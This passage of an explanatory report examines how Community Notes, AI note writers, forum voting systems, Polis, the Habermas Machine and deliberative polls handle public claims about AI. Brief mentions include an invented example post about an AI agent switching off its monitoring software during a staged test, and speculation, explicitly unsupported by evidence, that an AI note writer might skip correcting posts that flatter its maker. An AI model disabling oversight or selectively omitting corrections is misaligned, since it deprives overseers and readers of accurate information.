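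The effect on a post's total spread is much smaller. In Slaughter's data, the average noted post would have had 2,234 reposts without a note and had 1,975 with one. The difference of 259 is 46% of the reposts expected after the note but only 12% of the total, because about three-quarters of the sharing had already happened when the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced total reposts by 15%. They calculate that the reduction would have been 52% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

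Notes have less effect on how many people see a post. Views after the note fell by 13.5%, so most of the later audience still saw the claim, with a correction underneath. Some evidence suggests that the correction changes what people believe. In a Twitter survey cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, people who saw a helpful note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post. *Trust the crowd*, an experiment on claims about homelessness, found crowd-written corrections as effective as expert ones at reducing people's confidence in false claims.

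Some users also delete their posts after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.40 threshold for display, and found that a visible note raised the odds of deletion by 94%. An earlier version of the paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), reported that users had deleted 9.8% of posts without a visible note. Odds are the chance of deletion divided by the chance of no deletion, so raising them by 94% from that baseline gives a deletion rate of about 17%.

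Notes reduced reposts about equally among left-leaning and right-leaning users. Reposts fell by 68% among people who had never interacted with the author, but by only 59% among people who had. The effect was also weaker for accounts with many followers, so a note may reduce reposts of a famous AI researcher's mistake less than reposts of a little-known user's.

### Why an earlier study found no drop

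*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that introducing notes reduced engagement with misleading posts. The researchers had only each post's final count of retweets and likes, so they couldn't track how engagement changed after a note appeared. Instead, they compared posts from before and after October 2022, when Twitter made notes visible to all its American users.

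Compared with posts whose critical notes never appeared, posts with helpful notes lost 35.5% of their retweets after the change. But posts that contributors had defended as accurate, which displayed no note, lost 39.5% in the same comparison, so something other than the notes had probably changed on the platform.

When they compared noted posts directly with the defended ones, they estimated that noted posts got about 17% fewer retweets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval implied by their figures runs from 41% fewer to 17% more. That range includes the 15% fall in the later study, so the two results don't conflict. The first study was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size, and it covered a period when notes took more than two days on average to appear.

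### Late notes and missing notes

Published figures for the delay range from six hours to more than sixty, mostly because researchers measured different intervals. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) give the newest figure for the full delay in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*. They analyzed a year of X's data for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation.

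| Source | What it timed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues, spring 2023 | Post to visible note | Median about 23 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues, 2022–2024 | Post to visible note | Median 18 hours, mean 63 |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, 2025 | Post to visible note | Median over 15 hours |
| R Street Institute, 2025–2026 | Written note to first verdict | Median about 6 hours |

Means are much higher than medians here because a few notes take many days. R Street's figure is low because it leaves out the time before anyone writes a note, and it includes notes that raters rejected. The medians for the full delay suggest that the system has become faster, although the studies sampled different posts.

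Notes reduce reposts much more when they appear quickly. In Slaughter's data, notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 25%, while notes that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. Posts with those late notes got more views and replies than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to something people had stopped discussing.

X shows fewer than one in ten proposed notes. The share is higher when counted by post, because several people may write notes on one post. X showed a note on 17% of the posts in Slaughter's data and 15% of those in Chuai's. Neither figure includes misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note. De la Fuente and colleagues came closer to measuring true coverage by sampling popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% of those posts received a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

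The gaps are larger on divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes about elections were less likely than others to appear, and they conclude that the system under-moderates polarizing content by design. The reward for rating in line with the final verdict may add to the problem. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that after X introduced that reward, notes on controversial subjects were less likely than others to reach helpful status.

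De la Fuente and colleagues estimate that about half of visible notes concern culture, lifestyle and other light subjects. They suspect that filling the gaps with notes on more divisive subjects might make people across the political spectrum trust the system less, but nobody has tested this. The notes that do appear can be very accurate, at least on Covid, where medical professionals checked 205 notes and found 97% of them accurate.

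### What people do after a correction

A public correction can also affect what the person corrected shares next. *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* compared Community Notes with replies in which an individual Twitter user linked to a fact-check by the website PolitiFact. The researchers analysed more than 700,000 tweets by people who had received either kind of correction. They recorded whether each tweet cited a source from the other side of politics and how much its subject differed from those of the person's earlier tweets.

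After a reply from an individual, people immediately cited fewer opposing sources. The range of subjects they discussed also narrowed, but in only one of the study's two analyses. The researchers found neither change after a Community Note, and the range of subjects briefly widened.

*Individual Misinformation Tagging Reinforces Echo Chambers; Collective Tagging Does Not* describes the individual replies as shorter, more toxic and more emotional than the notes. The difference in effect remained after the researchers adjusted for wording and speed, so they think people may also see a note as more legitimate because a varied group of raters has approved it.

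This evidence is weaker than an experiment would be, because nobody assigned the corrections at random. People in both groups had also been exploring more than usual just before the correction, so some of the later narrowing may be a return to habit. One analysis reduces that problem by comparing people with others who would receive the same kind of correction later.

If the pattern holds for AI, a sceptic who starts reading safety research and misstates a result would be more likely to keep reading after a Community Note than after a sneering reply.

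### The supply of volunteers

About 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month, and about 605,000 write or rate one. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compare these figures with Wikipedia, which has more than 250,000 active editors a month. The most productive 1% of note authors have written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024. New authors are leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

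Showing more notes might not keep volunteers from quitting. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether people give up because nobody sees their work. They compared first-time writers whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with those whose notes fell just short. It was unclear whether having a first note published made people more likely to write another.

Meta's version had a similar shortage early on. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a Meta executive's figures from September 2025: more than 70,000 contributors had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6% of them, or roughly 900.

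Ratings are also scarce. In practice, a note needs about ten to appear, and more than half of the undecided notes on X have fewer. This scarcity makes coordinated rating easier. If a note needs about 90% approval, as in the eight-rater example, two hostile ratings out of ten would block it. Shadow of Ezra could call on a large Telegram audience, but a note about an obscure AI safety test might attract so few raters that a small group chat could block it.

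Even a note that is never approved can mislead people. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. The system never approved it, but contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz wrote a tweet based on the note, but the tweet is no longer up.

### AI note writers

The AI accounts that X has admitted since September 2025 have relieved the shortage of note writers. In the first seven months, 27 AI accounts enrolled and 24 wrote notes, according to the R Street Institute.

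| September 2025 to March 2026 | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated helpful among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time from note to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |

The difference in speed was not statistically significant. Raters who disliked an AI-written note were less likely to call it biased or speculative than raters who disliked a human-written one, but more likely to say the post didn't need a note.

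These figures exaggerate how much better the AI writers are. About 18% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, a kind of note that X doesn't display and AI accounts can't submit. Leaving those out raises the human share from 8.9% to about 11%. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Their own AI writer submitted 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. 18% of the human notes were shown, compared with 13% of the AI notes. The human rate was twice as high as usual on these posts, so much of the AI lead in R Street's data probably comes from which posts the AI accounts wrote about.

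The AI notes still received better ratings. Li and Bakker's AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came second and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. The scoring model lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

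AI accounts have since become far more important. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI system built by X's own team. It predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, drafts several versions and discards weak ones before submitting. In June 2026, it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of the ratings. When someone else also proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier.

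Outside developers have been less successful. Of 65 AI accounts that began the admission process, 32 submitted notes for rating and 19 were still active.

The Community Writer also withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves raters' time, but a coordinated group could use a few early hostile ratings to get a good note withdrawn before most raters see it.

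The effect of the growth in AI-written notes on volunteers is less clear. On 42% of posts with a visible note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. People may also have given up competing with faster AI systems, or never noticed the post. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, argues that power over Community Notes is passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By June, more than half of the visible notes came from a single company's system.

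That matters particularly for AI, because the Community Writer runs on Grok, a model made by SpaceXAI, which also runs X and competes with other AI developers. Raters can reject a biased note, but if the system seldom corrected posts that flattered SpaceXAI, ratings would not reveal it, because the missing notes would never be rated. There is no evidence that the system behaves this way. Since X publishes the notes and the Community Writer's code, outsiders could check by comparing how often it writes notes on similar posts about different companies.

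### Which claims about AI a note can handle

No published study seems to have examined notes on claims about AI itself. The closest is *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), which covers AI-generated pictures and videos. About 11% of the notes in its data mention AI, but these are concentrated among notes about AI-generated media. Success at identifying fake pictures is little evidence of how Community Notes would handle an argument over AI risk.

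Whether a note could cover a claim about AI is better judged by what the note would have to establish. The posts in this table are invented, but the review and the survey are real.

| Kind of claim | Post | What a note could add |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | "This model scored 95% on the exam." | The published score, and how many attempts the model had |
| Quotation | "Experts find only 'weak plausibility' for AI escaping control." | The review blamed immature testing methods, not low risk |
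| Incident | "An AI agent switched off the software monitoring it." | Researchers had staged the event as a test |
| Contested interpretation | "This test proves that AI models are plotting against us." | What the researchers did and what they concluded |
| Forecast | "AI will kill us all by 2035, and most AI researchers agree." | The median researcher in a 2023 survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment a 5% chance |

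Notes work best for claims about benchmark scores, quotations and incidents, because raters can check these against a public document. When the document comes from the company that built the model, raters can confirm only what the company reported, not what happened, and the note's wording should make that clear. Notes can also add context to claims that are accurate but misleading, such as the quotation about weak plausibility.

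Notes on technical claims may also arrive too late, because raters need longer to check them. An AI note writer could read a long report quickly, but raters would still need time to check its note, or would have to trust the AI. Plain wording may make notes more effective at reducing reposts. In Slaughter's data, notes that a ten-year-old could read were associated with a 47% fall in later reposts, compared with 39% for notes written above a tenth-grade level, although the posts themselves may have differed.

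Contested interpretations are harder for Community Notes to address. Two researchers can agree on every line of a test transcript and still disagree about whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. A note can't settle that disagreement, though it can correct the facts that an interpretation depends on. A note that takes a side may also pass simply because most raters in both parties share one view of AI. A note that reports what the researchers did and concluded avoids much of this problem, because people who disagree about what a test means can still agree that the description is accurate.

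Developers of AI note writers have a reason to avoid such subjects, because X lets an AI writer submit more notes if its earlier ones did well. A net success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A developer who wants to reach more posts therefore does better to have the AI write notes on fake photographs than on arguments about whether a model has goals.

A forecast cannot be checked until its date arrives. Before then, a note can correct only the factual claims around it, such as what a survey found or what a forecaster said last year. A note added after that date would reach almost none of the people who read the forecast, because about 95% of tweets get no meaningful views after two days, according to research that Chuai and colleagues cite in their first study.

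Leaving forecasts without notes could make them seem more credible, because readers who are used to seeing corrections may assume that a post without one has passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for it with their data. A survey experiment could test for it by showing people a feed in which some false benchmark scores carry notes, then asking how much they believe a forecast of extinction or guaranteed safety that has no note.

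## Forums that vote separately on quality and agreement

A Community Note can't settle forecasts or contested interpretations, which need room for argument. Much of the long-form argument about AI risk takes place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The sites look alike because they share software. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, chose LessWrong's code because the forum's old technology was reaching the end of its life, according to the Centre's *EA Forum 2.0 initial announcement*.

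### How the votes add up

On both forums, a vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, which is the total of votes on their posts and comments. According to *Vote strength*, a LessWrong help page, a normal vote is worth one point from someone with no karma and two from someone with 1,000. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, whose value rises faster. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, an EA Forum discussion, lists the lower steps for strong votes as one point at zero karma, two at 10, three at 100 and four at 250. One established user there had a strong vote worth eight.

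LessWrong added strong votes in 2018 because its developers thought a single click could mean too many things. People upvoted a comment because it helped the conversation along, because it was important enough for others to find later, or just because they liked it. The developers intended a strong vote to mean that something was important. A user can cast one on every comment, and the developers relied on good faith and the slight nuisance of holding the button down to discourage this.

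Votes still mixed agreement with quality. In *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, LessWrong's Oliver Habryka argued that many people upvote only what they agree with. This favours arguments for what readers already believe, even though the most valuable comments are likely to be rigorous arguments for unpopular positions.

LessWrong first tried a more elaborate system in *Open thread Jan 2022 vote experiment* (2022), which had separate scores for qualities such as truth and truth-seeking. Some participants complained about the mental effort, and one expected to write worse comments while worrying about all the scores. That June, the site settled on two votes for comments. Readers use the first to show roughly whether they want to see more comments like this one, and it affects the comment's position and the author's karma. They use the second to show whether they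 agree, and it affects neither. The EA Forum copied the system about two months later.

### An unpopular comment under one vote and two

Suppose a post argues that AI will probably cause human extinction, and a comment carefully argues that the chance is below 1%. Twenty people vote on the comment, and each vote counts for one point. Six agree with the comment and find it valuable, nine disagree but find it valuable, and five disagree and think it adds nothing.

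A second comment says only that the post is right. Fourteen of the twenty agree and six disagree. Seven think the comment is worth reading, five don't, and eight give no opinion.

| Comment | One vote, cast by agreement | Two votes: quality | Two votes: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful dissent | −8 | +10 | −8 |
| Short endorsement | +8 | +2 | +8 |

A single vote puts the endorsement first, while separate votes on quality and agreement put the dissent first and show that most readers reject its conclusion. The difference depends on how the nine people who value the dissent but disagree with it would vote under the single-vote system. If all nine had voted to reward quality, the dissent would have scored +10 under that system too.

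Strong votes can undo this. If two of the five people who dislike the dissent are established users and each takes off eight points instead of one, the dissent's quality score falls from +10 to −4, below the endorsement's.

The second vote also helps only if people use it differently from the first, and some users doubted they would. One EA Forum user commented that they could not imagine strongly disagreeing with something and still wanting more people to see it. Other readers disagreed with that comment but upvoted it as a useful contribution.

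A comment that makes four claims gets only one agreement score, so readers can't tell which claim people reject. The score can also mislead because one vote can count for many points. One comment on LessWrong's announcement reached −10 for agreement after a single vote. The EA Forum removed strong agreement votes in 2023.

### Reactions, long threads and yearly reviews

LessWrong introduced inline reactions in 2023. They let readers attach a label to a particular phrase, which helps when a comment makes several claims. The labels in *LessWrong reacts* include "Strong Argument", "Weak Argument" and "That's a crux". A crux is a question whose answer would change the mind of one or both sides in a disagreement, so marking one shows the other person which point is worth arguing about. Readers can also see who left a reaction, whereas agreement votes are anonymous. LessWrong dropped the label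 "I'd bet this is false" because people used it to disagree emphatically and almost never bet.

Threads can also last longer than in a feed. People can keep replying under a post for weeks, and its author can add dated corrections. EA Forum staff also return selected posts to the top of the front page. Posts can still lose attention quickly. One author complained that a post that took five months to write spent less than a day on the front page.

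In LessWrong's yearly review, the community judges posts that are one to two years old. *LessWrong Review* says this delay leaves time for hype to fade and flaws to surface. The first review, *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, began in late November 2019 and took nominations until December 1, then allowed a month for written reviews and a week for voting. Authors could revise their posts in response, and the organisers offered $2,000 in prizes for the best posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviews. *The LessWrong 2019 Review* adds that a high score doesn't always mean that everyone found a post true and important, so the review also lets people find out what others think of it.

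A year or two is long enough to check many claims about what AI models will soon be able to do, but much less useful for checking arguments about extinction. The reviewers also come from the community that upvoted the posts, so a mistake that most of them share could go unnoticed in both rounds.

### How forum users corrected a report on AI forecasts

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of expert predictions. The institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. David Mathers, one of the panel's forecasters, told forum user Yarrow Bouchard that the survey should change her estimate, so she looked up the question.

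On November 14, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that people could choose only between slow, moderate and rapid progress, and that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal. She found the more serious problem over the following days. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

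Bouchard explained the difference with the example of a volcano that has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050. The share of volcanologists who say in 2050 that it has erupted will still be close to 0% or 100%.

Experts may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, which makes the LEAP answers harder to interpret because a forecaster's answer can differ from the probability they assign to rapid progress. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. They would write about 36% if they gave the average share they expect (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), or 20% if they gave the single most likely share.

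Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, replied on November 17 and agreed to add that each scenario was only the "best matching" of the three, but still said the results could be expressed as probabilities. Bouchard raised the volcano example the same day. On November 20 she explained the error in full and asked other users whether she was wrong. A user called titotal agreed with her and raised the matter with the institute.

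By December 2, the institute had changed both the report and its forum announcement to state that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress had been rapid. December 2 was 18 days after Bouchard's first post and 12 days after her full explanation. Titotal published a detailed analysis on December 6.

Mathers also changed his mind in public, in the comments on Bouchard's post. He admitted that he had misread the question, even though he was one of its forecasters. He largely withdrew his claim that the survey should have shifted her view, but still thought it showed that her view was far from that of most experts.

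The correction spread beyond the forum. The blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the new wording in a December summary of the survey, but an automatically generated summary under the institute's own announcement kept the "23% chance". The new wording also couldn't fix the answers, because nobody knows how many panelists misread the question the way Mathers did. Murphy defended asking about a future vote, saying that this lets the institute score and reward the forecasts.

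The long thread, the dated corrections and an author who read the forum probably did more to fix the error than the voting system. Some readers downvoted Bouchard's post at first, and Mathers asked them not to downvote it just because it was abrasive and went against the consensus among effective altruists. The post later reached a score of 39. This case is also only one success, and errors that nobody noticed would leave no thread to study.

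### Status and shared assumptions

Bouchard credited titotal with convincing the institute of the error, "which I could not do". Titotal may have explained it better, but a user's standing can affect whether people listen, and karma weighting lets standing affect scores directly. A commenter in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* objected that insiders get up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Sixteen is the top of the scale, but a LessWrong developer said the highest weight anyone actually had was about ten points, which only two or three people had reached.

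Smaller gaps in voting power still matter when few people vote. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, another EA Forum discussion, one user supported weighting but thought an eight-point vote was too strong against a newcomer's two. The user had seen a couple of heavy downvotes bury reasonable comments that were deep in animal welfare threads.

Defenders of weighted voting reply that equal votes would give control to whoever arrives when a thread becomes popular. They argue that established users know the site's standards and are less likely to be trolls or to run several accounts. Another participant in the same discussion said that weighting is part of the reason moderation is sustainable, and that posts with negative scores usually deserved them.

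Weighting votes by karma probably protects standards, but it also protects the opinions of the people who set them. On the EA Forum, the users with the most karma tend to be the most active and probably the most committed to the movement. If they share a mistaken assumption about AI, posts that rely on it will earn karma, which gives their writers more influence over later votes. A separate agreement vote only partly helps, since people often judge an argument to be better when they like its conclusion. Unlike Community Notes, which discounts approval that comes from one side of a disagreement, these forums count it in full and give it extra weight when it comes from users with high karma.

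Visible scores also influence how people vote, a problem similar to the information cascades that Habgood-Coote describes. Some LessWrong users vote to move a comment towards the total they think it deserves, so a score of 30 does not represent 30 independent judgements. One user suggested hiding the score from readers until they have voted.

The agreement vote can also discourage the people it is meant to protect. One prolific LessWrong commenter said that negative agreement scores felt like a permanent label marking them as an outsider, and that they expected to take part less. Another feared that people would press "disagree" instead of writing an objection. Others were happy to see disagreement on a comment that people had also upvoted.

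Nearly all the evidence on these questions consists of observations by people who build or use the sites. LessWrong's team said the two votes had worked as hoped on more than 15 trial threads. *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, a user's analysis of the software the sites share, argues from the software's features that it encourages rationality and long-form writing. In 2023, LessWrong began something like a controlled test by turning reactions on by default for half of new posts. It soon turned them on for all new posts because the team wanted data faster and expected too few posts for a useful comparison.

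No published study seems to have measured whether the second vote makes dissenting comments rank higher, or whether anyone's beliefs become more accurate as a result. The sites' records could help answer the first question because they include scores from before and after the change, but answering the second would require asking readers about their beliefs.

### Why the design may not work on a mass platform

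Some users of these forums found two votes per comment tiring, even though they had chosen to join sites about careful reasoning. People scrolling a feed on a phone have less reason to make the effort. When Twitter added a step to retweeting in 2020, many of the extra comments that resulted were a single word. LessWrong's reactions were not ready for phones at launch because they were hard to fit onto a small screen.

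Karma weighting might do more harm than good. If X gave more voting power to people whose posts had the most likes, it would favour accounts that already do well under engagement ranking. The forums also depend on users not abusing strong votes, and an organised group like Shadow of Ezra's Telegram subscribers would have no reason to refrain.

The LEAP correction also depended on the forum being small. One of the report's authors saw the criticism within three days and answered it by name, which is much harder when a post draws thousands of replies. A moderated community within a larger platform, such as a Reddit forum on AI, would be a more realistic place to try separate votes, and could do so without giving established members' votes extra weight.

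## Deliberation tools and what they have shown on AI

Agreement votes on a forum show how many readers accept a comment, but not whether its supporters all come from one camp. Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, sorts voters into camps and searches for statements that every camp accepts. Two other methods require more from participants. The Habermas Machine uses language models to write a statement that a small group can endorse. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after participants receive a balanced briefing, hold small-group discussions and question experts.

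### How Polis finds agreement across groups

The organiser of a Polis conversation asks a question, such as how governments should regulate advanced AI, and supplies a few short opening statements. Participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each statement. They can add statements of their own, but they can't reply to other people's. The software groups people who vote alike, without using information about their party or background.

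It then gives each statement a score called group-informed consensus, which multiplies together one number from each group:

Score = product over all groups of (agreeing votes + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

Each number is roughly the share of the group that agrees. The added 1 and 2 keep the number from being extreme when few people have voted. If only one person in a group has voted, and agreed, the group gets 2/3 instead of 100%.

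Suppose a conversation about AI has a group of 100 people and a group of 40, and everyone votes on two invented statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 40 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Governments should halt the training of more powerful models." | 90 | 10 | 71% | 0.23 |
| "AI companies should have to report serious incidents." | 70 | 28 | 70% | 0.48 |

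The first score is 91/102 × 11/42 and the second is 71/102 × 29/42. Total support is almost the same, but the statement on incidents scores twice as high because most people in both groups accept it. The larger group gets no extra weight for its size.

This is a form of bridging, like the model behind Community Notes, but Polis groups people by their votes on the subject under discussion, which could matter for AI. In the earlier example, nine in ten raters from each party approved of a note dismissing extinction warnings. With 100 raters from each party, the note would get a Polis score of 0.80 if raters were grouped by party. It would score only 0.05 if they were grouped by their view of AI, with the 180 who approve in one group and the 20 who object in another. Polis can find the second grouping only if people vote on enough statements to reveal it and the software treats such a small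 minority as a group.

Protecting minorities also makes statements easy to block. If 200 newcomers vote like the smaller group and reject incident reporting, its score falls from 0.48 to 0.08. If 200 newcomers vote like the larger group and support it, the score rises only to 0.62.

High-scoring statements can also be too vague to help a legislator decide anything. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that AI should benefit humanity. Because people vote without giving reasons, a high score doesn't show whether the groups have seen the same evidence or made the same mistake.

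In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tried to turn public agreement into usable policy. They gathered views in online dialogues, picked out points that appealed across divides, and used GPT-4 to draft clauses from them. Experts and the public then revised the draft before a final vote. The expert stage is valuable on a technical subject like AI because experts may catch popular factual errors.

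### How the Habermas Machine writes a shared statement

Polis can only rank statements that somebody has already written. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* on a system that writes new ones, which they tested with more than 5,000 participants in the UK. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

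Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which took about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
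4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if counting an election and shows the group the leading drafts, which its members then rank themselves.
5. Members write critiques of the winning draft. The system produces revised drafts in the same way, and the group ranks those too.
6. Everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in the fourth step tends to favour compromises. Suppose five people discuss whether companies should need a licence to train the most powerful AI models. Two rank a draft in favour of licences first and a draft against licences last. Two others do the reverse. All four put a compromise second, and the fifth person puts it first. The compromise beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so it wins even though it is only one person's favourite. If one draft beats every other head to head, the Schulze method,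 one way of counting such rankings, always picks it.

In the experiment, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those written by human mediators. The mediators took several minutes, and the system took seconds. Groups were less divided on the issue afterwards. The researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. This extra weight might help a lone dissenter on AI, or it might just reward people for complaining.

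These results measure how much people like a statement. The second model learns what people will accept, so an inaccurate draft that people like can score higher than an accurate one they dislike. Asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, a divided group might settle on "a small but real risk" because nobody objects to it, regardless of what the evidence supports. The main evidence also comes from the system's developers, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done "relatively little empirical work" on how well language models support deliberation.

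Later projects have added more interaction. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes a platform that combines private reflection, a conversation with an AI agent, a display of other users' opinions and AI-written follow-up questions. One researcher said that groups with an AI moderator produced "overwhelmingly" positive petitions and took this as a sign of higher quality. But a positive petition can be mistaken. Showing users other people's opinions could also start an information cascade unless users give their own first.

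Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure never talk to each other, so it is debatable whether they are deliberating. They respond to a draft rather than to one another's arguments, and nobody has to answer a question from someone who disagrees. A defender could say that participants give reasons through their critiques, and that a written process protects shy people from being talked over. Tessler and colleagues give the system a limited role, assuming that human moderators or other software would collect the opinions and manage any live conversation.

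The lack of conversation matters most when one person knows something the others don't. Suppose one member of a group knows that researchers staged a widely shared AI incident as a test. In a conversation, that member could tell the others, and they could ask how the member knows. The Habermas Machine might include the fact in a draft, but it predicts how people will rank the drafts from what they wrote before learning the fact, so a draft that leaves it out could easily win.

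### What Meta's forum did to opinions about AI

Deliberative polls do have participants talk to each other. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several on AI, using an online platform with an automated moderator that prompts people who haven't spoken. Participants join video calls in groups of about ten, queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time, and discuss proposals that come with arguments for and against. Each group then drafts questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

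The best documented of these polls took place on October 28 and 29, 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave, including what sources they should use and whether they should act like humans. A control group of another 1,108 people only answered the surveys.

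After the weekend, more people in every country said that AI has a positive impact.

| Country | Change in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | +4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | +4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Brazil | +4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

All four increases are statistically significant, but it is hard to tell how much deliberation contributed to them. Chang and colleagues' table comparing participants with the control group covers policy proposals, not this question. Answers can also change between surveys without deliberation: in the German control group, support for chatbots that seem human without telling the user fell by half a point on a ten-point scale.

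The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, and it rose in the other countries too. Some people may have become more positive because a chatbot impressed them, which could have happened without the expert panel.

The results for policy proposals are more convincing because they compare participants with the control group. Of the 144 comparisons (36 proposals in each of four countries), 30 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about seven. The largest difference was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell by 1.1 points more among participants than among controls. In the United States, the difference on the same proposal was 0.6 points.

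In Spain and the United States, views of AI in general improved, but agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points, so participants did not simply become more trusting. In Brazil, the claim that lost the most support was that chatbots increase the spread of false news. The survey measured opinions, so it can't establish whether this change made participants' views more or less accurate.

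Even the comparison with controls has a weakness, because many people dropped out after random assignment. About a third of the roughly 16,000 people interviewed by the polling company YouGov were interested in taking part. Of those invited to deliberate, 39% showed up, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people willing to fill in a second survey. In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event.

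Public opinion has also had three years to change. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from this year, and in each one most American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A similar event today would therefore probably start with a warier public.

### Whether people reconsidered or just drifted together

If opinions move closer together after a discussion, people may have learned from one another or merely conformed. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these by checking whether people changed places relative to each other. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate a proposal to license AI companies 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings later become 4, 5 and 6, they have converged and kept the same order. Ratings of 6, 5 and 4 would be just as close together, but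 Ana would now be the keenest and Carla the least keen.

The researchers measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after. Ignoring ties, it is the number of pairs still in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if every pair stays in the same order and −1 if every pair reverses.

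Goyal and colleagues applied this measure to the 2023 forum and to an earlier Meta forum on safety in virtual worlds, which had more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries. The correlation was lower among participants than among controls on 97% of the questions in the earlier forum and 93% in the later one, so deliberation reshuffled opinions more than answering a survey twice did. Controls consistently moved closer together, while participants converged on some questions and moved further apart on others.

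This is good evidence that people don't just drift towards the middle, but opinions can reshuffle without careful thought. Tired participants who answered the second survey at random would also lower the correlation. Because the control group received no briefing, the comparison can't separate the effect of talking to other people from that of reading the materials.

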